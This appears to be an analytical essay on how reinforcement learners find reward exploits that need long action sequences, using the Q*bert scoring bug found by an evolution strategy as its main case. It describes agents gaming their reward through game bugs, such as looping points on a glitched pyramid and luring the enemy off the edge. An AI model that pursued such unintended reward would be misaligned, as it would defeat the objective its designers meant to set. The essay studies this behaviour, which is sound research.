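# Exploits that require long action sequences, and whether exploration or capacity decides if they are found

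## How a learner comes to try a long sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts in a game or simulator, a scoring rule converts the results into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to increase that reward. An exploit is any way of raising the measured reward that the designers did not intend, whether it uses a software bug or an action the rules permit. Programs find many exploits by chance within minutes. Other exploits raise the reward only after a long series of exact actions, with no earlier sign that the series will work, and most learning systems never trigger them.

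Suppose a game has a character who walks along a corridor, and the player controls it with four buttons. Each coin on the floor is worth one point, and reaching the door at the far end is worth ten and ends the game. One complete play is called an episode. The rule for choosing a button from what the screen shows is called the policy. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The game has two flaws, both of which are exploits. The first is that coins grow back whenever the character leaves the screen, so pacing back and forth at the edge earns more than walking to the door. The second is that pressing a particular series of twelve buttons at the door makes the score rise without end. A player pressing buttons at random will soon come across the first exploit. Random presses at the door produce the second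 about once in 4^12 tries, or one in 17 million, and the first eleven correct presses earn nothing.

### Capacity, budget, depth and prior knowledge

If one system finds the door trick and another misses it, calling the first a more powerful optimizer could mean at least four different things.

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which describes training a program on a notoriously hard Atari game, separates two problems. A learner must first find a sequence of actions that leads to reward, which is the exploration problem. It must then remember the sequence and adapt it to slightly different situations, which is the learning problem. Capacity, meaning how complex a policy the model can represent, mainly affects learning. Researchers usually gauge capacity by the number of parameters. The door trick needs very little capacity, only enough for a list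 of twelve buttons and a way of keeping count. A network a thousand times larger could not store the trick any better and, other things equal, would be no more likely to find it.

Capacity can still be the limit when the sequence is long and the scenery varied. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, Salimans and Chen removed most of the exploration problem by starting episodes from late positions in a recorded human game. They still needed a significantly larger network than was usual for Atari before the program could beat the recording, which lasted about 15 minutes.

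Finding the sequence depends on the other three factors: search budget, prior knowledge and exploration depth. The search budget is the number of episodes, frames or samples that a search may use. Prior knowledge is what the system already has from demonstrations, pretraining or hints. For example, a player who has read about the door trick needs only one attempt. Exploration depth is the number of specific actions that a search can string together within its budget without any reward along the way. Depth depends partly on the other two factors, and in the simplest case it can be found with a short calculation.

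### The cost of blind search

Suppose an exploit needs N specific actions in a row, and the learner takes each of them with probability p, independently of the rest. One attempt succeeds with probability p^N. The average wait for a success is therefore (1/p)^N attempts. Set that equal to a budget of B attempts, take logarithms, and the reachable depth comes out as

N ≈ ln B / ln(1/p).

This depth is typical rather than a hard limit, because a search with exactly that many attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

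| Chance p of each required action | Depth with a million attempts | Depth with a billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 1/18 (random choice on a full Atari joystick) | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 1/4 (the corridor game) | 10 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 131 | 197 |

The length of sequence a learner can expect to find grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. At p = 1/2, a thousand times more attempts adds ten steps. Raising p from 1/2 to 0.9 adds more than a hundred, so prior knowledge can put sequences within reach that no realistic number of attempts would. A bug worth a million points is as hard to find by blind search as one worth ten, because the size of the reward doesn't affect the odds.

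The situation in the top row of the table is common in practice. ε-greedy, a widespread exploration method, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and picks at random with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and four buttons, the learner picks any particular action that looks bad one time in forty. It can therefore go very deep along a route it already favours, but can hardly get four steps into one that looks unprofitable.

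The N in the formula should count the places where the learner must get something right, because a raw count of button presses will overstate the difficulty. For example, Salimans and Chen write the chance of fetching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge as a product of five chances: getting down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jumping over a skull, and climbing a third ladder. Uniformly random play gets that key about once in half a million steps, which is no rarer than nineteen heads in a row. The route takes many more than nineteen button presses, but many of them can be wrong without ruining the attempt.

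The clearest example is the blind cliff walk, which Salimans and Chen took from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) by Schaul and colleagues. An agent starts at one end of a row of N states. In each state, one of two actions moves it to the next state and the other sends it over the cliff and back to the start. The agent gets a reward only at the far end. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, so what the agent learns about one state doesn't carry over to another. A random sequence of actions reaches the reward with probability 2^-N, so the agent needs on the order of 2^N random steps before it has a reward to learn from.

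Salimans and Chen ran a standard policy-gradient method on this problem. This is a form of gradient-based reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network or table in a direction computed from the rewards its actions earned. They counted the steps until the policy solved the walk with 95% probability, averaged over 20 random seeds. The count grew exponentially with N when episodes began at the normal starting point, but only with the square of N when they began at later states. The table was always large enough to hold the solution, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

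Rewards along the way can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. If a sequence has forty coin-flip steps and a single reward at the end, the learner needs 2^40 attempts on average, or about 1.1 trillion. With a second reward at step twenty, it needs about a million attempts to find the first reward, after which it can learn to repeat the first half reliably, and about another million for the second half. With a reward every ten steps, the total falls to roughly four thousand. The number of attempts depends mainly on the longest unrewarded stretch and hardly on the full length of the sequence. This assumes that the rewards lie on the route. In the corridor game, the regrowing coins draw the learner away from the door, which further lowers p for the twelve odd presses.

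The same barrier appears in current language models, where the actions are tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a model of 1.5 billion parameters a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a named tip. The untrained model never produced a correct path. Four training methods, some of them designed for sparse rewards, then scored zero throughout, because a batch of answers that all earn zero yields a gradient of zero. When an equal share of easier graphs, with five arms of five nodes, was mixed in, the same model learned the hard task under the same algorithm. Two other kinds of easier graph did not help. Graphs with only two arms taught the model to check two branches and stop, and graphs with very short arms taught it a simple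 lookup. This is one small model on one artificial task, but the network was the same in the runs that failed and the run that worked, so a difference in capacity cannot explain the different results.

### Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

So far each action has been a separate gamble. That describes most gradient-based learners, which explore by adding randomness to every action as it comes. There is another way, and *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets the two side by side. Write sₜ for what the agent observes at time t, aₜ for its action, μ for the policy and θ for the policy's parameters. Noise in the actions gives

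aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ) + εₜ, with a fresh εₜ at every step.

Noise in the parameters gives

aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ + ε), with one ε drawn at the start of the episode.

Under the second rule, the agent plays a whole episode with slightly altered parameters, so it takes the same unusual action every time it meets the same situation. It might turn back at every coin in the corridor from start to finish, whereas action noise would only cause small departures from its usual route. If one draw of the parameters in a hundred produces some fifty-step deviation, that deviation should appear within about a hundred episodes, and its length does not multiply the number of episodes needed.

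Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, tested exploration on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, close to a reward of 0.001, and a reward of 1 is at the far right. A standard learner with ε-greedy noise failed completely once the chain was moderately long. The same learner with parameter noise solved much longer chains within the limit of 2,000 episodes. In two simulated control tasks with rare rewards, swinging up a pole and driving a car up a hill, only parameter noise led to a successful policy. None of the forms of action noise they tried reached a single reward.

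Plappert and colleagues acknowledge that the chain favors their method, because the solution is to go right every time and a single change to the parameters can easily produce that. They expect parameter noise to do less well where the right action differs from state to state. In the blind cliff walk, the policy is a table with one independent entry per state, so random noise in the entries of an untrained table gets each state right with probability one half and all N of them right with probability 2^-N, which is no better than choosing actions at random. Parameter noise helps only when many decisions share parameters and a single change happens to move them all in the way the task needs. Plappert and colleagues found that it did not explore enough on Montezuma's Revenge, and on a swimming task with scattered targets every version of one of their learners failed, with or without parameter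 noise.

An evolution strategy explores by adding random noise to a policy's parameters. It scores each variant on whole episodes and moves towards the best. This kind of search found the Q\*bert scoring bug. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated humanoids to walk and got gaits that went sideways or backwards, which they never saw with TRPO, a gradient-based method. They also argue that evolution strategies should have an advantage in long episodes. A policy gradient has to spread credit over every action, and the random error in its estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy's estimate uses one score per episode, so its error does not grow in that way.

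Consistent deviations are not necessarily useful. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly altered networks tended to take the same action whatever the screen showed. They had to change how the network normalized its inputs before the variants behaved differently enough to pick up occasional rewards. Their method also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. If every variant scores zero, the scores don't indicate how to improve the network, whether the learner uses an evolution strategy or a policy gradient.

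Gradient-based learners can use parameter noise too. Plappert and colleagues added it to ordinary gradient-based learners and beat the published evolution-strategy scores on 15 of 21 Atari games, using 25 times less data. So when an evolution strategy finds something that a gradient method missed, the kind of noise could explain the difference, as could the absence of gradients.

Recent work has applied weight noise to language models, where temperature usually controls exploration by making the choice of each token more or less random. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, point out that temperature cannot change the order in which a model ranks its options. The second-ranked token therefore never gets more than a one-half chance, and a solution that needs N second choices in a row takes at least 2^N samples on average at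 any temperature. Noise in the weights can move a second choice to the top. Their best method made modest gains. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it solved 44.0% of problems against 43.0% for standard training on one model, and 46.9% against 45.4% on another. Using a single shared perturbation per training step did slightly worse than standard training on the first model.

*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that parameter noise helps more when answers are longer, as the theory would suggest. The paper compared parameter noise with the best temperature setting during training, and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. Parameter noise gained 8.9 percentage points on the AIME 24 competition problems, where answers ran to about 2,000 tokens, but only 0.1 points on the AMC 23 problems, where they ran to about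 740. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the temperature method already solved 99.9% of the AMC problems, which left almost no room for a gain. On AIME 25, with answers of about 1,000 tokens, the gain was only 0.6 points. In a smaller model, parameter noise also lowered the success rate on a single attempt from 33.8% to 31.9%. Most strange attempts fail, so they are often practical only in a search that can make many attempts.

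### When random exploration is enough

The exponential formula describes a search that learns nothing from failed attempts, and a learner that does learn from them can do far better. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for methods that consider how an action may position the agent to learn something later, even if the action itself yields neither reward nor information.

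In the example, a diver starts at the top left of an N by N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1, with equal probability. Each move right along the diagonal carries a tiny penalty, and the action that moves the diver right varies from cell to cell. The diver reaches the chest only by moving right N times in a row, so random play reaches it with probability (1/2)^N. For N = 50, that means about 1.1 quadrillion episodes (the paper's "quintillion" is an error).

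Adding random noise to the best-looking action does no better than this order of magnitude. A learner that explores only for immediate information does worse. Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, moving right there brings a penalty and teaches it nothing immediately, so it stops doing so and may never reach the chest. An optimistic learner assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how, learns the buttons in at least one new cell on the diagonal each episode, and reaches the chest within N episodes. Osband and colleagues favour a randomized learner, which draws one guess about the value of every action before each episode, consistent with everything seen so far, and acts on that guess until the episode ends. Half of the guesses include treasure, so it can expect to succeed within about 2N episodes. For N = 50, this reduces the number of episodes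 from about a quadrillion to about a hundred, without changing what the policy can represent.

The diver knows that there is a chest, but a learner facing an unknown bug has no such belief to be optimistic about. Designers often fill the gap with an intrinsic reward, a bonus for novelty or apparent progress, which in effect treats every unfamiliar situation as a possible chest. Osband and colleagues warn that bonuses for rarely visited states work well only when the measure of novelty fits the task. In the corridor game, a bonus for new screens would not reward eleven correct presses at the door if they left the screen unchanged.

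Most successful systems have used no deep exploration at all, which raises the opposite puzzle of why random exploration works as often as it does. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, start from a very simple planner. At each point in the game it tries every possible series of k actions, finishes each series with m episodes' worth of random play, averages the scores, and keeps the first action of the best series. With A actions available and episodes of T steps, this takes T²·A^k·m steps of play. Since m can be written as A raised to the power log_A m, the cost is T²·A^H, where

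H = k + log_A m,

for the cheapest k and m that reliably find the best policy. H is the effective horizon: roughly, how far the learner must search exhaustively before random play can tell it which way is better. The worst case for any algorithm grows with A^T.

Three of the paper's examples refine the rule about unrewarded stretches. If one exact sequence earns 1 and everything else earns 0, H is about as large as T, and blind search needs a number of attempts exponential in T. If each correct action earns its own reward, H stays small however long the game is. Surprisingly, H is still small in the third case, where all of those separate rewards are held back until the end of the episode. Each correct action raises the final total whatever the other actions were, so averaging the totals from random play reveals which actions are correct. A long stretch without reward defeats blind search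 only when the actions are worthless except in combination, as in the door trick or any bug that has no visible effect until its whole trigger sequence is complete.

Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated every state of 155 benchmark games and puzzles, some with tens of millions of states. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that scores best when followed by purely random play. PPO, a widely used gradient-based method, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. PPO solved the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where H is at most 10.2, in under 1.5 million training steps, while the worst-case formula gives an upper limit of more than 10^25. H also predicted how much a pretrained starting policy would speed up learning, since such a policy can replace random play in the definition. Prior knowledge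 enters the theory through that starting policy, much as it enters the simple formula through a larger p.

In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the result to games with chance in them by making the same environments repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. They built a learner that explores purely at random and then fits a neural network to the results. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN, another standard method, could solve, and none of those where both failed. Exploration and learning are separate stages in this learner, so the agreement suggests that standard methods also succeed mostly where random play provides enough information.

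The theory has limits that matter for bugs. Computing H requires a complete table of the game's states, and to keep it manageable Laidlaw and colleagues used episodes of 10 to 200 steps, far shorter than a full Atari game. H also leaves out generalization, which means using what worked in one situation in a similar one. A learner that carries a trick from one level to the next may therefore get further than its effective horizon would predict.

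## The Q*bert scoring bug found by an evolution strategy

Q\*bert is an arcade game from the early 1980s in which the player hops an orange creature around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and changing it to the target colour earns points. When every cube has changed to the target colour, the player gets a bonus and a new pyramid. The main enemy is Coily, a purple snake that chases the player. The player loses a life by touching Coily or hopping off the edge. According to Arcade History's page on the Atari version, the game has five levels of four rounds each and then repeats the fifth level. Researchers train their programs on this version, made for the Atari 2600 home console, using an emulator that imitates the console on an ordinary computer.

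One network trained on Q*bert in *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) sometimes never gets past the first pyramid. The next pyramid should appear after the agent changes the last cube. Instead, the cubes start to blink, no enemies threaten the agent, and it gains points rapidly while hopping between cubes in what looks like a random pattern. Its score is close to a million by the end of the episode. The game's own counter only goes up to 99,999, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, so it rolls over repeatedly.

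The million-point score reflects the time limit more than the agent's skill. An episode could last up to 25,000 decisions of four frames each, or 100,000 frames, which is about 28 minutes of play. The bug therefore yields roughly 40 points per decision, and a longer episode would presumably have produced a higher score.

### The canonical evolution strategy

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could compete with gradient-based learning on Atari games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg found the Q*bert bug by accident while testing whether a much simpler algorithm from the 1970s, which they call the canonical evolution strategy, would do as well.

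The policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. Its design is close to that of DQN, a gradient-based learner also tested on Atari games. The network receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each joystick action. The agent always takes the action with the highest number, so all of its exploration comes from noise added to the parameters.

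Training starts from a random list of parameters, θ. In each generation, the algorithm makes 798 variants of θ by adding a different draw of random noise, σεᵢ, to each. The number σ sets the size of the mutations and stays fixed throughout. Every variant plays one episode. The algorithm then sorts the variants by score, discards all but the best 50, and moves θ by a weighted average of their noise:

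θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀),

where ε₁ belongs to the best variant, ε₂ to the second best, and so on. The weights are

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / Σⱼ(ln 50.5 − ln j), with j running from 1 to 50.

The best variant gets 8.2% of the weight, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%. The top ten together get about half. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first included a standard rule for adjusting σ during training but dropped it because σ hardly changed over the few thousand updates they could run.

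These weights depend only on rank, so a variant that scores a million moves θ no further than one that wins its generation by ten points. If a single variant found the bug by luck, θ would shift only slightly towards it, and the next generation might well not trigger the bug again. The exploit probably persists only if several variants trigger the bug in the same generation, or if the same kind of variant keeps winning.

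OpenAI's evolution strategy instead uses the ranks of all the variants to estimate a gradient:

g = (1/σλ) Σᵢ rᵢεᵢ,

where λ is the number of variants and rᵢ is the rank of variant i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then passes g to the same kind of optimizer that trains ordinary neural networks. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that this estimate has the same form as REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method, except that the noise is in the parameters. So the rival in their comparison was itself a close relative of gradient-based learning, although neither method computes gradients through the network.

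The Freiburg group used the game's real points, whereas many gradient-based learners clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one. Clipping would probably not have hidden this bug, because the points come in a steady stream and even clipped rewards would add up. It matters more for an exploit that yields a single large reward.

The second setting is that training episodes continued after the agent lost a life, which allows a search to learn strategies that sacrifice lives. In a thread opened in 2018 on AtariAge, a forum for players of old consoles, a user called Atariboy wrote that in the researchers' video, the agent throws away three lives by jumping off the bottom row, then clears the pyramid with its last one. A learner whose episodes ended at the first lost life could not have learned that route. But nobody has shown that the lost lives help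 to trigger the bug, and other routes may lead to it.

### One successful run in three

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained each method three times on Q\*bert, using 400 processors for ten hours per run. They label this "5 hours" because it equals five hours on 800 processors. They also saved each network earlier, after the equivalent of one hour or after a billion frames, whichever came first. They tested every network in 30 games.

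| Method and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical, 1 hour | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's method, 1 hour | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
| Canonical, 5 hours | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
| OpenAI's method, 5 hours | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Each entry is the mean over the 30 games with its standard deviation. The Freiburg group ranked the runs separately at each time point, so the best run after one hour may not be the best after five. The scores for OpenAI's method come from the group's reimplementation, because OpenAI had not released its Atari code. OpenAI had reported a Q\*bert score of only 147.5. The Freiburg group attributes such differences mainly to keeping the episode limit fixed in its own training runs.

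None of the networks saved after an hour scored more than 8,275, so a study that stopped then would have reported no sign of the scoring bug. The search budget therefore partly determined whether the bug was found.

The mean of 263,242 is misleading, because the network never scored anything like it. In 22 of the 30 games it failed to exploit the bug and scored low. Suppose that all eight successful games scored H and all the others scored L. Then

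mean = (8H + 22L)/30 and standard deviation = (H − L)·√(8/30 × 22/30) ≈ 0.44(H − L).

The reported figures give H ≈ 980,000 and L ≈ 2,000. The standard deviation exceeds the mean because the network scored nearly a million in a quarter of the games and far less in the rest. In a typical game it scored lower than the best network from OpenAI's method, which scored 12,775 every time.

Timing probably explains the 22 failures. The test games differed in how many idle actions, up to 30, the agent took before it began to play. Nine of the twelve entries in the table have no spread, which suggests that the emulator added little or no other randomness. The idle actions evidently made no difference to those nine networks, but they could easily spoil a trick that depends on where Coily is at a particular instant. Training did little to correct this, because each variant played only one episode per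 generation. In a lucky episode, a variant that triggered the bug from one start in four looked as good as one that triggered it every time.

Six runs are too few to show that the canonical method is better at finding such bugs. It succeeded in one of three runs, and OpenAI's method succeeded in none of three. The 30 games count as one discovery because they all test the same network. If the choice of method made no difference and exactly one of the six runs succeeded, there would be a 50% chance that it was a canonical run. If OpenAI's method had a true success rate of one in three, it would still fail in all three runs 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91% for the canonical method and 0% to 71% for OpenAI's.

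The canonical method also had more chances to find the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran it three times on each game for each of six values of the number of variants to keep, then chose 50 for the comparison. OpenAI's method got three runs per game. Across all eight games, the canonical method did significantly better in 9 of 24 paired comparisons and worse in 7, which gives no reason to expect a large difference on Q\*bert.

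Random seeds alone can produce differences that look convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one gradient-based method on a simulated running task, with identical settings but different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer add in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that the usual tests can misjudge the risk of error when the data violate their assumptions. Scores that are either a few thousand or nearly a million violate those assumptions badly, so counting successful runs is safer than comparing average scores.

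The number of runs needed to tell the two methods apart depends on how often each finds the bug. If the canonical method finds it in a third of its runs and OpenAI's never does, the expected result from 15 runs of each is five successes against none, which is just enough for significance at the usual 5% level. If OpenAI's method instead finds it in a sixth of its runs, a standard power calculation gives about a hundred runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gets a similar number from the same kind of calculation for a gain of two percentage points in its own experiments. At 4,000 processor-hours per run, two hundred Q\*bert runs would take 800,000 processor-hours. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, estimates that reliably identifying the best algorithm takes hundreds to thousands of seeds for each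 algorithm and task.

The successful run does show that a network of 1.7 million parameters can represent a policy that triggers the bug, and that a simple search can find one without demonstrations or hints. The two canonical runs that failed are more useful for the question of capacity. They had the same network design, algorithm and budget as the successful run, and equally little prior knowledge, and differed only in their random numbers. Chance therefore decided which of these three runs found the bug, though the odds of success may still depend on the other factors.

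### Luring Coily off the pyramid

The canonical method found a second exploit in the same game. The agent waits until Coily is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the agent collects the points for killing an enemy, and the cycle repeats. In their preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life by jumping but earns enough points from the kill to gain an extra one. In the conference version, published later that year, they instead described a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

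Players already knew a version of this trick. Atari Compendium, an enthusiasts' site that lists bugs in old games, credits Tom E. Swingle with discovering that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not lose a life. The player can roll the score counter over without leaving the first pyramid. The agent uses a slightly different version, jumping to the left from a cube just below the top.

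This exploit is much easier to learn than the blinking pyramid. Every repetition brings an immediate reward, which reinforces the jump once the search has made it at the right moment. But jumping off the edge normally loses a life, and a learner that has discovered this will rarely jump, and even more rarely with Coily in exactly the right place.

On other games, the same search settled on simple policies. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine with limited oxygen, most runs of both evolution strategies produced an agent that dives to the bottom and shoots left and right until its air runs out. In the racing game Enduro, the agent keeps to the middle of the road, accelerates, and bounces off cars in front of it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that these policies trap the search because they are easy to reach and score much better than random play. Five times as much training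 often made little difference. The canonical evolution strategy's best Enduro score rose from 84.9 to 86.6. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 1,307 to 2,850, but the median rose only from 1,188 to 1,203.

In Seaquest, an agent that surfaced for air would last longer, and it would not need a bug to do so. But it would have to stop shooting to surface, and only when the oxygen gauge was low. Plappert and colleagues expected parameter noise to be weak in such cases, where the right action depends on the situation. The method that found an unknown bug in Q\*bert thus missed an ordinary and fairly short strategy in Seaquest, so it is hard to credit the Q\*bert result to generally deeper exploration.

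There is also little reason to think that evolution strategies are especially prone to exploits. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one to adjust all the parameters of language models that had billions of them. They report that it was less susceptible to reward hacking (the field's usual term for exploits) than the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Language models start with much prior knowledge, so the result may not carry over to a network that learns Q\*bert from scratch.

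### What triggers the scoring bug

When news of the bug spread, several players suspected the emulator. The research software used an old version of the Atari emulator Stella, and some people who tried to reproduce the bug failed. A few weeks later, in a thread that mckafka99 opened in 2018 on the same forum, gsampson35 reported having done it on a console and pointed to a video. To trigger the bug, a player follows the agent's moves through the first pyramid, pauses for a split second when the round ends, and then moves. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention in their published version that the bug has been reproduced on the original console, so the flaw is in the game itself.

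Atari Compendium gives more detail, partly credited to a Glen Sampson, who is evidently the same player. Without the slight pause, the same moves make a red Coily appear, and the next round then begins normally. With the pause, a player can stay on the glitched pyramid and keep scoring. At first the player can move only on the bottom two rows, and must jump while the cube underfoot is blue to climb higher. Jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left returns the player to the normal game. Reaching the top brings on a black Coily and garbled graphics, and the round resets.

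The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered the agent's tricks. This was wrong about the luring trick and is doubtful about the scoring bug. In mckafka99's thread, a player called FujiSkunk recalled meeting the bug on the Atari version years before, often enough to know that it was a fault in the game, though never reliably. It happened when FujiSkunk tugged at the joystick during the end-of-round bonus to get a quick start on the next pyramid, and Coily was always on the board at the time. FujiSkunk usually fell off the pyramid before making any use of the bug and never noticed the extra points. In LS650's thread, another player, Mr SQL, remembered seeing the blinking pyramid once on a real console without knowing what caused it.

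These are forum recollections posted after the video had shown everyone what to look for, and nobody can check them. FujiSkunk's account does contain details that the researchers had not published, such as the need for Coily to be present. If it is accurate, people had already stumbled on the bug, and the agent's contribution was a way to score points with it.

The original developers' ignorance of the bug is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they never worked on the Atari code and had no particular reason to know its faults. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but that he did not expect the arcade version to show it. He also said he did not know the home version's code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls it surprising that the original developers were unaware of the bug after decades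 of play, though it acknowledges that they had made a different version.

The only detailed explanation of the cause comes from a forum user, ChildOfCv, who studied the game's code and posted a theory in LS650's thread in July 2020. The game keeps a list in memory of the horizontal positions of falling objects, with one entry for each row of the pyramid below the top. The memory location right after the list holds the timer that counts down the end-of-round bonus. Coily's movement cycle counts down through 14 animation states. At state 7 the game chooses his next cube, and at state 0 it moves him there. When a round ends, the game resets the state to a high number to freeze him. If he has already passed state 7, the game chooses again and he moves two cubes instead of one.

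The agent completed the round with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would have carried Coily past the sixth and last row to a nonexistent seventh. ChildOfCv guesses that the game then writes Coily's horizontal position where a seventh entry would be, but that location holds the bonus timer. The game keeps overwriting the timer, so the timer never reaches zero and the round never ends.

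This would explain why Coily disappears and why his noises continue. It would probably also explain why the points keep coming, if the game awards the bonus for as long as the timer runs. It agrees with FujiSkunk's observation about Coily, but does not explain the pause or the black Coily that appears when Q\*bert reaches the top. ChildOfCv called it just a theory and had not yet watched the game's memory while the bug was running.

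If the theory is roughly right, finding the bug takes less deep exploration than the length of the sequence suggests. The agent makes dozens of hops before the bug appears, but the game awards points for changing cubes along the way, so any learner that improves at the game will reach the end of the first pyramid. Three things must then coincide: the last hop must land on the bottom row with Coily just above, the round must end in the second half of Coily's cycle, and the next hop must come after a short pause. The points then start almost immediately. This makes the bug very different from the door trick in the corridor game. FujiSkunk triggered it by accident repeatedly, which suggests that the coincidence is not extremely rare.

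A learner could still miss the bug for a very long time. Once a policy can reliably clear the first pyramid, it will tend to finish on the same cube with Coily in much the same place. If that position does not trigger the bug, another million games played the same way will not reveal it, and a larger network would not help. A search that keeps trying different ways to finish the pyramid has a better chance, whether the variety comes from noise in the parameters or from another source.

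## High Q*bert scores from other kinds of search

In October 2017, four months before the Freiburg result, a gradient-based learner called QR-DQN-1 averaged 572,510 points on Q\*bert. This is evidence against the common claim, prompted by the Freiburg result, that only gradient-free search could have found the scoring bug. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) lists the score in a table of 57 Atari games but doesn't discuss it. The same table gives 26,646 points for a sister version, QR-DQN-0, 23,784 for an earlier method called C51, and 13,455 for a human tester.

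Saying that the bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million therefore leaves out QR-DQN-1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call their scores unprecedented, which may be true of single games, since their best network reached about 980,000 when the bug worked. But that network averaged only 263,242, less than half of QR-DQN-1's average. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018) also overlooked QR-DQN-1's earlier score in *Fractal AI*, where they give 27,543 as the best Q\*bert score by any learning method.

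QR-DQN-1 is a counterexample to the claim that gradient-based learners cannot reach such scores. It may also be a counterexample to the claim about the bug, but that depends on how the agent earned its points, which an average score does not show.

### A small change in the loss function

DQN predicts one number for each joystick action, the expected total future reward. QR-DQN predicts 200 numbers for each action, called quantiles, which together describe how much that total could vary. The 20th quantile, for example, estimates a total that the agent will fall short of about one time in ten, and the 180th one that it will fall short of about nine times in ten. The agent still chooses the action whose quantiles have the highest average.

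During training, the algorithm compares each prediction with a target made from the reward just received and the predictions for the next screen. Let u be the target minus the prediction, and let τ be the level of the quantile, between 0 and 1. QR-DQN-0 adjusts its network to reduce the loss

ρ(u) = |τ − 1[u < 0]| · |u|,

where 1[u < 0] is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The prediction therefore settles where about nine targets in ten fall below it. QR-DQN-1 uses the same weights but replaces |u| with

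L(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ 1, and |u| − 1/2 otherwise.

QR-DQN-0 and QR-DQN-1 differ only in how they treat small errors. For the middle quantile, the gradient of QR-DQN-0's loss has a size of 0.5 whether the error is 3 or 0.01. QR-DQN-1's gradient is the same size when the error is 3, but only 0.005 when the error is 0.01. Dabney and colleagues introduced this smoother loss because they suspected that the gradient's abrupt change of direction at zero error might limit a neural network's performance.

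Both versions use DQN's network with the same enlarged output layer, and both use ε-greedy exploration, with ε falling to one random action in a hundred, so the twentyfold gap between their scores doesn't come from capacity or a new way of exploring. QR-DQN-1 also shows no sign of exploring unusually deeply in other games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, which both have very rare rewards.

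Both versions also trained for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play. The evolution strategy almost certainly used far more. Even a thousand of its updates would have required 798,000 games, which would have to average about four seconds each to fit into 200 million frames. A larger search budget therefore cannot explain QR-DQN-1's high score.

The loss function can only indirectly affect whether the agent finds a bug. It changes the predictions slightly, which sometimes changes the action the agent takes, and from then on the agent plays different games and learns from different data. On Q\*bert, this could determine where the agent and Coily are when the last cube changes colour. But a different random seed would have the same kind of effect.

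### Evidence that the run was lucky

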